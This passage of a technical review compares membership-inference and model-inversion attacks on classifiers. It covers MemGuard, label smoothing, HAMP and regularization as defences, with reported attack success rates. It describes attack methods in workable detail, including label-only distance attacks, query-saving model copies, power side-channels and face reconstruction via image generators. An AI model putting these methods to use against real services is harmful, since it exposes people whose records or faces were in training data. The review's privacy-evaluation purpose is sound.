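| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the attack on the probabilities to guessing. But an attacker who sees the probabilities also sees which class has the highest one, and so can run the gap attack. The gap attack is right 73.9% of the time on the hospital records, so a result of 50.0% means the tested attack used the output badly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend this comparison as a general check. If an attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably hidden the signal that attack uses, but not membership itself.

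The attack failed because its designers had tuned it on shadow models without MemGuard, which is the same mistake as comparing a rescaled score with scores from unscaled shadow models. The attack had learned to associate high confidence with membership, and MemGuard's noise broke that association.

Tests by He and colleagues gave attackers shadow models with the same defence as the target. On CIFAR-100, MemGuard then reduced the best attack's accuracy from 97.6% to 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.0% that their label-only attack reached without any defence. MemGuard seems to have removed most of the information that the scores add to the label, but an attacker could still reach nearly the original accuracy using the label alone.

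Choquette-Choo and colleagues call defences of this kind confidence masking. Their examples include rounding the probabilities and returning fewer of them, and they argue that neither is likely to stop an attack that uses only labels.

### Measuring confidence through the predicted label

A label-only attack that queries only the unaltered example can do little better than the gap attack. To improve on this, the attacker alters the example and checks whether the predicted label changes. If an image keeps its predicted label after a large change, the model probably classifies the original with high confidence.

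The connection is exact in logistic regression with two classes. The margin of a correctly classified example is the size of its weighted sum, and its distance from the decision boundary is

distance = margin / length of the weight vector.

Suppose the weight vector has length 2 and two examples have margins of 12 and 20. Both confidences round to 1.0000, but the examples are 6 and 10 units from the boundary. An attacker who can measure those distances recovers the difference that rounding removed. The weight vector's length is the same for every example, so the attacker can rank the examples without knowing it.

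A deep network's boundary is curved, so distance is only an approximate substitute for the margin. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated the distance with an existing algorithm, HopSkipJump, which starts from an input that the network assigns to another class and moves along the boundary towards the image being tested, using only the predicted labels. They set the distance to zero if the network misclassifies the image being tested.

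On CIFAR-100, this attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the attack on the probabilities and 83.5% for the gap attack. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the attack on the probabilities, at an estimated cost of 25 cents per image. With fewer than 300 queries, adding random noise and counting how often the label stayed the same worked better than searching for the boundary.

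The version that needs the fewest queries sends the model slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image. With three rotations or a few shifts, it improved on the gap attack by three to four percentage points. It became stronger when the target had trained on shifted copies of its images, even though such training made the target more accurate on new images and weakened the other attacks. This is because the attack tests whether the network recognises shifted copies of an image, and the network had learned to recognise those of its training images.

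Most of the target models in these experiments had small training sets and were heavily overfitted. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also measured average accuracy, which does not show whether an attack can identify anyone reliably. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could find members at low false-positive rates.

### Label-only attacks at low false-positive rates

A single distance threshold for all images has the same weakness as a single confidence threshold, because easy images lie far from the decision boundary whether or not the network trained on them. In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) found that when the HopSkipJump attack flagged only the 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images it ranked as most likely to be members, 39% of those images had not been in the training data.

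Their own attack compares how the target and similar networks classify an altered version of each image. The attacker first trains several networks on other data from the same source. The attacker then uses some of them to gradually make the image harder to classify, stopping when the other networks' confidence in the correct class falls below a chosen level. The attacker sends the altered image to the target once. If the target still labels it correctly, the attack flags the original image as a member, because the alteration was enough to fool networks that had not trained on the original.

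The table gives the share of members found on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer residual network as the target.

| False-positive rate | Best earlier label-only attack | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 18.9% |

The test used 1,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one false positive, which makes the 6.7% imprecise. The figure at 1% is more reliable and shows a similar advantage. Stopping separately for each image was essential. When Peng and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, the attack found 2.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1.4%, only slightly better than guessing. As expected, MemGuard did not weaken the attack.

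*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind offline LiRA to distances. The attack moves the image in equal steps towards a fixed picture, such as an all-white one, and counts the steps until the label changes. It then fits a Gaussian to the counts from shadow models that did not train on the image, and calculates how unusual the target's count is. The white picture need not lie in the direction of the nearest boundary, because the attack measures every network in the same direction.

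The attack uses 5 to 30 queries per image. In some tests, it found more than ten times as many members as earlier label-only attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker also queries the target for labels on about 20,000 images to train the shadow models, but spread over many candidates, this still adds up to far fewer queries than using thousands for each one.

*LoMime* (2026) describes another way to save queries. The attacker uses the target's labels to train a copy of it, then runs the label-only attack on the copy, which can answer unlimited queries without the target's owner noticing. On shopping, location and hospital records, attacking through the copy came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of attacking the target directly. The whole attack needed about as many queries to the target as directly testing 1% of the training records. A per-user query limit would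 therefore have to be very strict to stop such attacks.

Hiding the scores may also fail if the attacker can get close to the hardware. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) describes an attack on models that run on small devices. The attacker measures the device's power consumption, which partly reveals the model's confidence, entropy and margin, even when the device outputs only a label.

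An attacker may not need any of these techniques to identify the most exposed training examples. Suppose a network's training set includes a clear photograph of a cat labelled "truck". If nearly all networks trained on this photograph would call it a truck, but only one in a thousand networks not trained on it would, the answer "truck" raises the odds that the photograph was in the training set about a thousandfold. Confidence scores could add to this evidence, but hiding them does not remove it.

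*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a test with mislabelled examples of this kind. The target model used HAMP, a defence by Chen and Pattabiraman that changes how the model is trained and then hides its confidence in a final step. A label-only attack identified 28.5% of the mislabelled members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This figure describes the risk to the most exposed records, since ordinary training examples are usually much harder to identify.

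## Training on softened labels

The defences described so far leave the network unchanged, so anything it has memorized about its training examples can still show in its answers. Label smoothing instead changes the training by taking some of the target probability from the correct class and sharing it equally among all the classes, so certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. This often improves calibration, but it also often makes training examples easier to identify.

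### A finite best margin

With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target probability is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. The table shows the targets for ten classes.

| Smoothing factor | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 1 | 0 | none, the loss always falls |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 4.7 |
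| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability minus its target. With a smoothing factor of 0.1, gradient descent therefore raises the true class's logit when its probability is below 0.91 and lowers it when above. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the margin is log(0.91/0.09), or about 2.3. At a margin of 10 the loss is at least 1.10, so a nearly certain correct answer has a higher loss than a moderately confident one.

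Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the confidence in the true label. The smoothed loss also depends on how the network divides the remaining 0.09 among the nine wrong classes, and it is lowest when each gets 0.01.

Smoothing sets these targets only for training examples, so confidence on new images can still be too high or too low. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, trained six pairs of face-recognition networks, one in each pair with hard labels and the other with a smoothing factor of 0.1. Smoothing increased the calibration error in five of the six pairs. One smoothed network classified 95% of test photographs correctly but had a calibration error of 45%, up from 9% with hard labels. A network that makes so few mistakes can't be that overconfident, so most of the error must be underconfidence.

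### Better calibration but easier membership inference

Smoothing improved calibration when Hintersdorf and colleagues tested it on 120 dog breeds. They trained their 50-layer residual network again with smoothed labels and gave the attacker a shadow model trained the same way. They also tried a different correction, the Laplace approximation, which lowers the trained network's confidence by treating the weights of its last layer as uncertain. The attack in the table applies a single threshold to the highest confidence score.

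| | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 98.5% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Test accuracy | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Calibration error | 25.1% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Attack AUC | 78.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| Members flagged | 84.0% | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| Non-members flagged | 39.0% | 24.0% | 38.7% |

With smoothing, the attack identified almost as many training examples as without it, and mistook far fewer other examples for training data. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 38.8 to 35.0 percentage points, so greater overfitting in the usual sense does not explain this result.

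The reported calibration errors and the distances between members' and non-members' score distributions give a rough estimate of average top confidence. With hard labels, the estimate is about 0.98 for members and 0.85 for non-members. With smoothing, it is about 0.90 and 0.59. Smoothing removed most of the unjustified confidence on non-members but lowered confidence on members much less, so the difference between the two averages more than doubled.

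The Laplace results are evidence against the general trade-off between calibration and privacy that Hintersdorf and colleagues expect. The method improved calibration as much as smoothing did but left all three of their attacks about as strong as before. It lowered the scores of members and non-members together, much as temperature scaling can. Better calibration alone therefore did not cause the extra leakage that smoothing produced in this experiment.

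### Why members stand out

Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the effect of smoothing depends on the attack. They trained small convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One attack flagged an example as training data if its loss was below the average training loss. The other trained a classifier on the full list of probabilities for some examples whose membership the attacker already knew.

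The table shows each attack's advantage (TPR minus FPR) with hard labels and with the smoothing factor that gave the best test accuracy. The figures after smoothing were calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

| Dataset | Smoothing factor | Loss attack: before | Loss attack: after | Probability attack: before | Probability attack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
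| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 35.8% | 24.7% | 18.5% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 68.9% | 46.7% | 49.9% | 79.2% |

Label smoothing weakened the loss attack on every dataset and strengthened the probability attack, by 59% on CIFAR-100. An attacker who could choose between the two did better with smoothing on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10. A developer who tested only the loss attack would have concluded that smoothing protects privacy on all three datasets.

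Kaya and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the smoothed labels. On a training image, its probabilities closely match the whole target, including the equal probabilities for the wrong classes. They don't match as closely on a new image, because the network still gives some wrong classes higher probabilities than others.

Suppose a ten-class network trained on smoothed labels classifies two photographs of cats, each with a confidence of 0.91 in "cat". The first photograph was in the training set, and the network gives each wrong class 0.01. The second is new, and the network gives 0.06 to dog, 0.02 to deer and a total of 0.01 to the other seven classes. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.094 for both, so an attack that uses only the loss cannot separate them. An attack that uses all ten scores can, because the wrong classes have equal scores only for the training photograph.

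The entropy is 0.50 for the member and 0.40 for the new photograph. An attack that treats low entropy as a sign of membership would wrongly rank the new photograph as more likely to be a member, although a classifier trained on shadow models that used smoothed labels could learn the right rule.

The loss attack may also have done worse because its threshold was the average training loss. With hard labels, a few badly fitted examples raise this average above the loss of most members. Smoothing gathers members' losses around a common value, so more members may have losses above the average and be classified as non-members.

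Hintersdorf and colleagues' attack saw only the top confidence and still improved, so equal shares among the wrong classes cannot be the whole explanation. In that experiment, training images came close to their target of about 0.9 while many new images fell well short of it, and this difference was enough to improve the attack. None of these studies separated the two effects, for instance by smoothing the correct class's target without setting targets for the individual wrong classes.

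### How general the effect is

Smoothing also helped the attacker on almost all of the six image datasets that He and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, it raised the best attack's accuracy from 0.976 to 0.988, averaged over four architectures, which halved the attack's errors. They give the same explanation as Kaya and colleagues, that members' probabilities for the wrong classes are more even.

They used very strong smoothing, with a target of 0.2 for the correct class and about 0.008 for each of the other 99, which corresponds to a margin of −1.4. The correct class still has by far the highest probability, so the network can classify well, but a low target does not make its outputs similar for members and non-members. The networks were the same heavily overfitted ones as in their other experiments, so the result is weak evidence about networks that generalize well.

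Chen and Pattabiraman measured the share of training-set members that attacks identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on Texas100, a dataset of hospital records. Label smoothing raised this share from 3.87% to 5.61% and test accuracy from 54.8% to 56.3%. They took the highest result from nine attacks, including LiRA with shadow models trained on smoothed labels, so the problem is not limited to attacks that use one threshold for every record.

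Smoothing did not increase leakage on every dataset tested. Reported leakage averaged 5.1% across three smoothed models, trained on hospital records, shopping records and CIFAR-100. Since it was 5.61% for hospital records, it can't have been above 10% for shopping records, compared with 14.4% without smoothing. The evidence supports a warning that smoothing can expose training data even as it improves accuracy and calibration, but does not show that it always does.

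### HAMP

HAMP, the defence by Chen and Pattabiraman, softens the labels much further and adds two other measures. It has three parts:

1. **High-entropy labels.** The developer chooses how much entropy the target must have, as a fraction of the maximum possible. With ten classes, half the maximum gives the correct class a target of about 0.74, and 90% of the maximum gives it about 0.35. Ordinary smoothing with a factor of 0.1 reaches only 22%.
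2. **An entropy regularizer.** During training, the loss falls when the network spreads its probability more evenly, even if the result does not match the target exactly.
3. **Altered outputs.** For each query, the model also classifies a random input, such as an image of random pixels. It then returns the random input's probabilities, rearranged so that the classes stay in the order the model gave them for the real input.

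For example, if the real probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 and those for the random input are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the model returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The predicted class and the ranking of the other classes stay the same. The returned numbers no longer indicate the model's confidence, so they also lose much of their value to honest users.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, HAMP reduced the share of members that the strongest attack found from 13.48% to 0.8% on average across five datasets. Test accuracy fell by 0.46 percentage points on average and by 1.1 at most. Chen and Pattabiraman then tested HAMP's parts separately on shopping records.

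| Parts in use | Test accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 14.37% |
| High-entropy labels | 81.8% | 4.76% |
| Regularizer | 81.1% | 3.39% |
| Altered outputs | 80.9% | 8.51% |
| Labels and regularizer | 81.2% | 1.86% |
| Labels and altered outputs | 81.8% | 0.82% |
| Regularizer and altered outputs | 81.1% | 2.90% |
| All three | 81.2% | 0.40% |

In this test, the two changes to training removed most of the leakage. They raised the average entropy from 0.389 to 4.485 for members and from 0.576 to 4.490 for non-members, close to the maximum of 4.61. Altering the outputs then removed most of the rest.

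In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) independently tested their own implementation of HAMP on CIFAR-10 and concluded instead that its protection came mainly from the altered outputs. The LiRA attack found 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when run on those outputs, and was much stronger when run on the unaltered probabilities.

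The studies used different data and networks, and Aerni and colleagues chose HAMP's settings to give the most privacy at a test accuracy of at least 88%. How much each part of HAMP protects may vary from one task to another. It matters which part provides the protection, because an attacker can get around altered outputs by using only the predicted labels.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP against attacks adapted to it. Their shadow models used all three parts of the defence, and their nine attacks included three that need only predicted labels. They also tested an attacker who first adds mislabelled copies of the target images to the training set to make those images easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, this attack found 52.4% of members without the defence and 0.34% with it.

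Their measurements nevertheless show that some information remained in the labels. Without HAMP, changing a CIFAR-100 image's predicted class took an average alteration of 0.342 for training images and 0.226 for new ones. With HAMP, the averages were 0.289 and 0.234, so training images still needed larger alterations.

Aerni and colleagues built a label-only attack that exploits such differences. It sends the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image and records which the model classifies correctly. A logistic regression, fitted to the outputs of shadow models, turns this pattern into a membership score. The attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA.

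They then measured the risk to the most exposed examples by giving 500 images random wrong labels and including each in about half of the training sets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attacks found about 30% to 70% of the mislabelled members across HAMP and two other defences, with HAMP at the lower end. Chen and Pattabiraman's average of 0.8% therefore understates the risk to an unusual record. Averages also understate this risk when there is no defence. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, LiRA found 4% of members overall but detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

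### Model inversion

Model inversion searches for inputs that a model assigns to a chosen class with high probability, to learn what the training examples of that class looked like. Unlike a membership attack, it doesn't require the attacker to have a record to test. Face recognition is the usual test case because each class is one person. For example, an attacker with a copy of a building's access-control model might try to reconstruct the faces of the staff it admits.

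The simplest attack starts from any image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence in the chosen person. With deep networks, the result usually looks like noise, because many meaningless images also get a confidence near one. Later attacks therefore search only among realistic faces. They use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and adjust those numbers instead of the pixels.

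Struppek and colleagues mostly used an attack of this kind called Plug & Play. It works in three stages:

1. Generate thousands of random faces and keep those to which the target model gives the highest confidence for the chosen person.
2. Adjust the numbers behind each face step by step to bring the model's output closer to that person's class.
3. Apply random crops and mirror images to the results, and keep the faces whose confidence stays highest.

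Near-certainty can hinder the attack in its second stage. If the search uses cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the chosen class's logit is p − 1, as in training, where p is the model's confidence in that class. The gradient's size is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.00005 at 0.99995, so it almost disappears once the model is nearly certain, even if the face still looks little like the person. An optimizer such as Adam can compensate by enlarging small gradients, but only until rounding makes them zero. The gradient stays large when the model is certain of a different class, so the problem arises late in the search.

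Newer attacks use losses that do not flatten out in this way. Plug & Play divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, then measures how far the result is from the ideal answer using a measure called the Poincaré distance. Suppose a three-class model gives an image the logits 20, −5 and −5, and the first class is the chosen one. Raising the 20 to 30 makes practically no difference to the cross-entropy, which is already below 0.0000000001, but it lowers the Poincaré loss from about 8.8 to 8.4, so this loss can still guide the search. Doubling all three logits would not change the Poincaré loss, so the search cannot reduce it just by scaling up the existing logits.

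Another attack, LOMMA, uses a loss based on the chosen class's logit, without the softmax. Struppek and colleagues tested it on a network trained with hard labels to recognise 1,000 celebrities in small photographs. Adding LOMMA to two older attacks raised the success rate of one from 16.0% to 53.6% and of the other from 43.6% to 73.0%. LOMMA also uses additional models, so the new loss may account for only part of the gain.

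### Positive and negative smoothing

Struppek and colleagues first tested how smoothing affects the search by training small networks on two-dimensional points from three classes. They moved a point until the network's confidence in another class exceeded 95%, then measured its distance to the nearest training point. With hard labels, the search took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units away. With a smoothing factor of 0.05, it took 3,113 steps and ended 0.65 units away. The smoothed network was highly confident only near its training data, so a search for high confidence ended close to that data.

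They also tried a negative factor. With ten classes and a factor of −0.05, the target is 1.045 for the correct class and −0.005 for each of the others. No probability can reach these values, so the margin has no finite optimum. The slope never falls below 0.045, whereas with hard labels it shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. The resulting network is extremely confident. On the points in the plane, the search passed 95% confidence after only 53 steps and stopped just past the boundary, far from the training data.

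The main experiments used large photographs of 530 people (FaceScrub) and 1,000 people (CelebA). In the table, a reconstruction succeeded if a separate network, trained on the same photographs, recognised the face as the intended person. For the last column, the researchers trained a new network on the reconstructions alone and counted how many of the real training photographs it classified correctly.

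| Dataset | Smoothing factor | Test accuracy | Attack success | Real photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 0 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 71.0% |
| FaceScrub | −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| CelebA | 0 | 87.1% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| CelebA | −0.05 | 83.6% | 26.4% | 7.1% |

Positive smoothing increased leakage, while negative smoothing greatly reduced it. The increase was larger when the network was trained on few photographs of each person. With ten photographs per person from CelebA, positive smoothing raised the attack's success rate from 36.3% to 60.4%.

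Some of that increase may come from better recognition, since test accuracy in the same experiment rose from 58.9% to 79.0%, and a network that recognizes a face better can reveal more about it. Struppek and colleagues checked this by stopping training early so that all the networks had similar test accuracy. On CelebA, the attack still succeeded more often against the network trained with positive smoothing (76.6% versus 69.4%), although that network was also nearly three points more accurate. On FaceScrub, the attack succeeded less often against the smoothed network (87.2% versus 89.7%), but they point out that this network had trained for only four epochs, compared with 19 for the other.

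Lower accuracy doesn't explain the effect of negative smoothing. Attacks on the networks trained on hard labels and stopped early still succeeded about 90% of the time on FaceScrub and 69% on CelebA, far more often than attacks on the negatively smoothed networks.

Most of the protection came from disrupting the search. When the researchers kept the same starting faces and changed only the network that guided the search, the attack's success rate fell from 83.3% with hard labels to 17.1% with negative smoothing. The gradients of the negatively smoothed network often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions from one step to the next.

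Vanishing gradients are not a sufficient explanation. If they were the main obstacle, going back to cross-entropy should have weakened the attack, but it raised the success rate from 14.3% to 23.6%. This was the best result among six changes to the attack, including different step sizes and other losses. Each test changed only one thing, so the tests do not rule out a stronger attack designed specifically for negatively smoothed networks.

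How well the defence worked also depended on the architecture. On a densely connected network trained on CelebA, negative smoothing reduced the attack's success only from 76.5% to 72.7%. On the small photographs, where the network had a simpler architecture, the result varied by attack. The table shows four attacks that differ in the information available to the attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Hard labels | Factor 0.1 | Factor −0.05 |
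|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED | The whole model | 43.6% | 68.9% | 24.1% |
| PLG-MI | The whole model | 71.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| RLB-MI | Probabilities | 52.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% |
| BREP-MI | Predicted labels | 49.0% | 56.3% | 48.7% |

Negative smoothing did not reduce the success score of PLG-MI, but the attack's reconstructions had little variety and poor image quality, so they revealed less than one would expect from that score. Negative smoothing also made no real difference to BREP-MI, which searches by estimating the distance to the decision boundary. As with MemGuard and membership inference, a defence that makes confidence scores less useful can leave the information in the labels intact.

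### Protecting against both attacks

None of these studies found a smoothing factor that protects against both membership inference and model inversion. A moderate positive factor such as 0.1 is a poor choice for privacy because it often makes both attacks more effective.

Much stronger positive smoothing can stop some membership attacks. Kaya and colleagues found that a factor of 0.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10 made the probability attack no better than guessing. Test accuracy fell by 1.5% and 10.1% of its original value, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the loss attack still had an advantage of about 19%. On CIFAR-100, even a factor of 0.95 left the probability attack stronger than it was with hard labels. For model inversion, Struppek and colleagues tested factors only up to 0.3. Leakage at 0.3 was about the same as at 0.1, and they give no reason to expect that a higher factor would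 protect the faces.

Struppek and colleagues suggest that negative smoothing could also help against membership inference by making confidence scores less informative, but they did not test this. It might well defeat an attack that applies one threshold to rounded scores, since more members and non-members would have a confidence of 1.0000. It seems less likely to work against LiRA. If negative smoothing doubled every margin, LiRA's likelihood ratios would stay the same. If it raised the margins of memorized images more than those of new ones, the attack would become stronger.

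Combining HAMP with negative smoothing would not work either, because HAMP's training requires low confidence and negative smoothing produces high confidence. HAMP's altered outputs should hinder an inversion attack that relies on the probabilities a service returns. But an attacker with a copy of the model can skip the alteration and search the underlying network, which was trained on strongly softened labels. It is an open question whether such a network reveals more than an ordinary one.

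A developer may therefore have to decide which attack matters more, and that depends partly on what the classes are. If each class is one person, as in face recognition, a typical image of the class can identify that person. If a class covers thousands of hospital patients, a typical record reveals little about any one of them, and membership inference is the greater concern.

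## Reducing the gap between training and test confidence

Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence but can widen the gap between its confidence on members and on non-members. Other kinds of regularization, which discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely, can narrow the gap. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues measured how much this helps against LiRA by re-evaluating the attack on networks trained more like those in commercial use.

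### Stronger regularization and transfer learning

Each setup had 256 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Every network served as the target once, with the others as shadow models. The baseline CIFAR networks were trained with Carlini and colleagues' recipe, which mirrors and shifts the training images and blanks out a patch. The regularized networks were also trained on rotated and recoloured images and on images with a patch pasted in from another image. Dropout switched off a tenth of their units at random during training, and their weight decay was twice as strong. The regularized networks for shopping records used 50% dropout and doubled weight decay. The transfer networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and were trained for only five epochs on the new images.

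The table gives the share of members that online LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss.

| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 99.94% | 93.63% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularized | 98.78% | 94.09% | 1.88 | 2.7% |
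| CIFAR-10 | Transfer | 98.70% | 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 96.75% | 69.30% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularized | 79.75% | 68.24% | 1.50 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Transfer | 92.71% | 83.56% | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 99.30% | 98.69% | 1.37 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Transfer | 99.29% | 98.94% | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | Baseline | 99.70% | 94.91% | 1.70 | 4.5% |
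| Shopping records | Regularized | 96.66% | 93.18% | 1.22 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, regularization narrowed the gap by lowering confidence on the training images. The baseline's average training loss was 0.0032, equivalent to giving every correct label a confidence of 0.997. Regularization raised that loss to 0.135, equivalent to a confidence of 0.87. The test loss rose only slightly, from 0.227 to 0.254, equivalent to a drop in confidence from 0.80 to 0.78. Transfer learning lowered the test loss to 0.165.

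A poorly calibrated model can still have a small gap between training and test confidence. The traffic-sign network with transfer learning classified about 99% of both training and test images correctly, but its average losses of 0.3145 and 0.3175 correspond to a confidence of only 0.73. The network was probably very underconfident, and LiRA did little better than guessing.

On CIFAR-10, regularization and transfer learning reduce leakage somewhat less than the table shows if the attacker picks the best version of LiRA for each kind of network. LiRA worked better on the regularized CIFAR-10 networks when it used variances shared across images, although a separate variance for each image remained better on CIFAR-100 and shopping records. The shared version found 3.5% of members on the regularized CIFAR-10 networks and 0.8% on the transfer networks. Compared with the strongest attack on the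 baseline, these results are about threefold and twelvefold reductions, rather than fourfold and twentyfold.

The transfer networks also had a different architecture, an EfficientNet instead of an 18-layer residual network, but that explains little of the improvement. A pretrained 18-layer residual network leaked 0.8% of members under the standard attack, close to the EfficientNet's 0.5%. These figures cover only the fine-tuning images, so they don't measure the privacy of the pretraining data.

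### What the loss ratio measures

A developer can calculate the loss ratio without running an attack, whereas Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues took about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10. One reason to expect the ratio to track LiRA's success is that LiRA is designed to detect differences in margin. The loss on a confident correct answer with margin m is about e^−m, so the logarithm of the ratio of two such losses is the difference between their margins. Averaging over many examples weakens this connection, because a few mistakes can account for most of the test loss.

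Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues report a clear monotonic relationship between the ratio and the share of members found across 41 configurations, but the table above has several exceptions. For example, CIFAR-100 leaked more at a ratio of 10 than CIFAR-10 did at 71, and shopping records leaked more at 1.70 than CIFAR-10 did at 1.88.

They also argue that the accuracy gap misses much of the risk, but across the ten models above, the gap correlates with leakage about as well as the loss ratio does (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.84). The ratio seems more useful for comparing networks with similar accuracy on the same task, as in this second experiment with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The attack used shared variances.

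| Changes during training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift and mirror | 93.0% | 714 | 8.5% |
| Shift, mirror and rotate | 93.4% | 239 | 8.0% |
| Shift, mirror and blank out a patch | 93.8% | 26 | 5.9% |
| Shift, mirror, rotate, recolour and paste patches | 93.7% | 1.59 | 1.9% |
| The same, with dropout and stronger weight decay | 93.2% | 1.42 | 1.2% |

Test accuracy stays within one percentage point while leakage falls sevenfold. But the risk does not fall in proportion to the ratio. Cutting the ratio from 714 to 239 made almost no difference to the attack, and most of the reduction in leakage came once the ratio was below 26.

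A low ratio can also mean that a network has learned very little. With extremely strong weight decay, the ratio was 1.00 and LiRA did no better than guessing, but test accuracy was 19%.

A developer can lower the ratio without making members harder to identify. Suppose a two-class network gives every member a margin of 10 and every non-member a margin of 5. The losses are 0.000045 and 0.0067, a ratio of 148. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves both margins and cuts the ratio to about 12, but an attacker who rescales the shadow models' scores can separate the two groups just as well as before. The ratio that training produces is therefore a useful warning sign, but rescaling the outputs makes it a poor one.

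### Models with the same accuracy gap

Carlini and colleagues had earlier compared many CIFAR-10 networks that differed in size, optimizer and data augmentation. Networks with larger gaps between training and test accuracy were generally more vulnerable to LiRA, but some with identical gaps differed 100-fold in the share of training examples LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More accurate networks also tended to leak more. This seems to be the opposite of the transfer-learning result, where the most accurate networks leaked least.

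Differences in training loss could explain both results. Consider two invented networks:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 80% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Large network | 100% | 95% | 0.002 | 0.20 | 100 |

Both networks have a gap of five points. The small one has not fitted its training data, so its confidence is similar for members and non-members. The large one has fitted every member with near-certainty, and is more accurate and easier to attack. When networks are trained from scratch, extra capacity can improve accuracy while also making them fit the training data more closely. With transfer learning, accuracy can improve without closer fitting because much of the accuracy comes from other data.

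This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Carlini and colleagues plotted leakage against accuracy, not loss, and the networks with nearly equal accuracy in the second experiment above differed only sevenfold. Average losses are also a poor guide to individual examples. Two networks could have the same loss ratio even if one has memorized a few very unusual images, which are the images LiRA finds most easily.

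### How reliable are the remaining detections?

The results so far use thresholds chosen on the target itself, which a real attacker could not do. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also set each threshold to the median of the thresholds that gave the intended false-positive rate on the other networks. The table shows the resulting precision (the share of flagged images that were members) of online LiRA on CIFAR-10.

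| Training | Intended FPR | If 1 in 10 candidates is a member | If 1 in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularized | 0.001% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Transfer | 0.001% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Baseline | 0.1% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Regularized | 0.1% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Transfer | 0.1% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

Regularization brings the IN and OUT distributions closer together, so the right threshold varies more from one network to the next. The 66.5% precision is an average with a standard deviation of 35 points, so an accusation against a particular network could be much more or less reliable.

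Part of this unreliability comes from the version of the attack used. With shared variances, the same attacker would have an average precision of 80.1% instead of 66.5%, and would find nearly three times as many members. Regularization considerably weakens the attacker's claims of membership, but 80% precision is still strong evidence when only one candidate in a hundred is a member.

A reproducibility test repeated the whole procedure 12 times on regularized CIFAR-10 networks, changing only the random seeds. At an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%, an average pair of runs flagged 2,142 images between them, including 954 that both flagged. All 12 runs together flagged 4,833 images, but only 367 of these were flagged in every run.

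Ranking the images by how far apart their likelihood ratios were with and without training on them gave steadier results, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Of one run's top 500 images, about 330 were also in another run's top 500, and most of the others were only slightly below the cutoff. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed records could therefore take a larger group from the top of the ranking instead of relying on a strict threshold.

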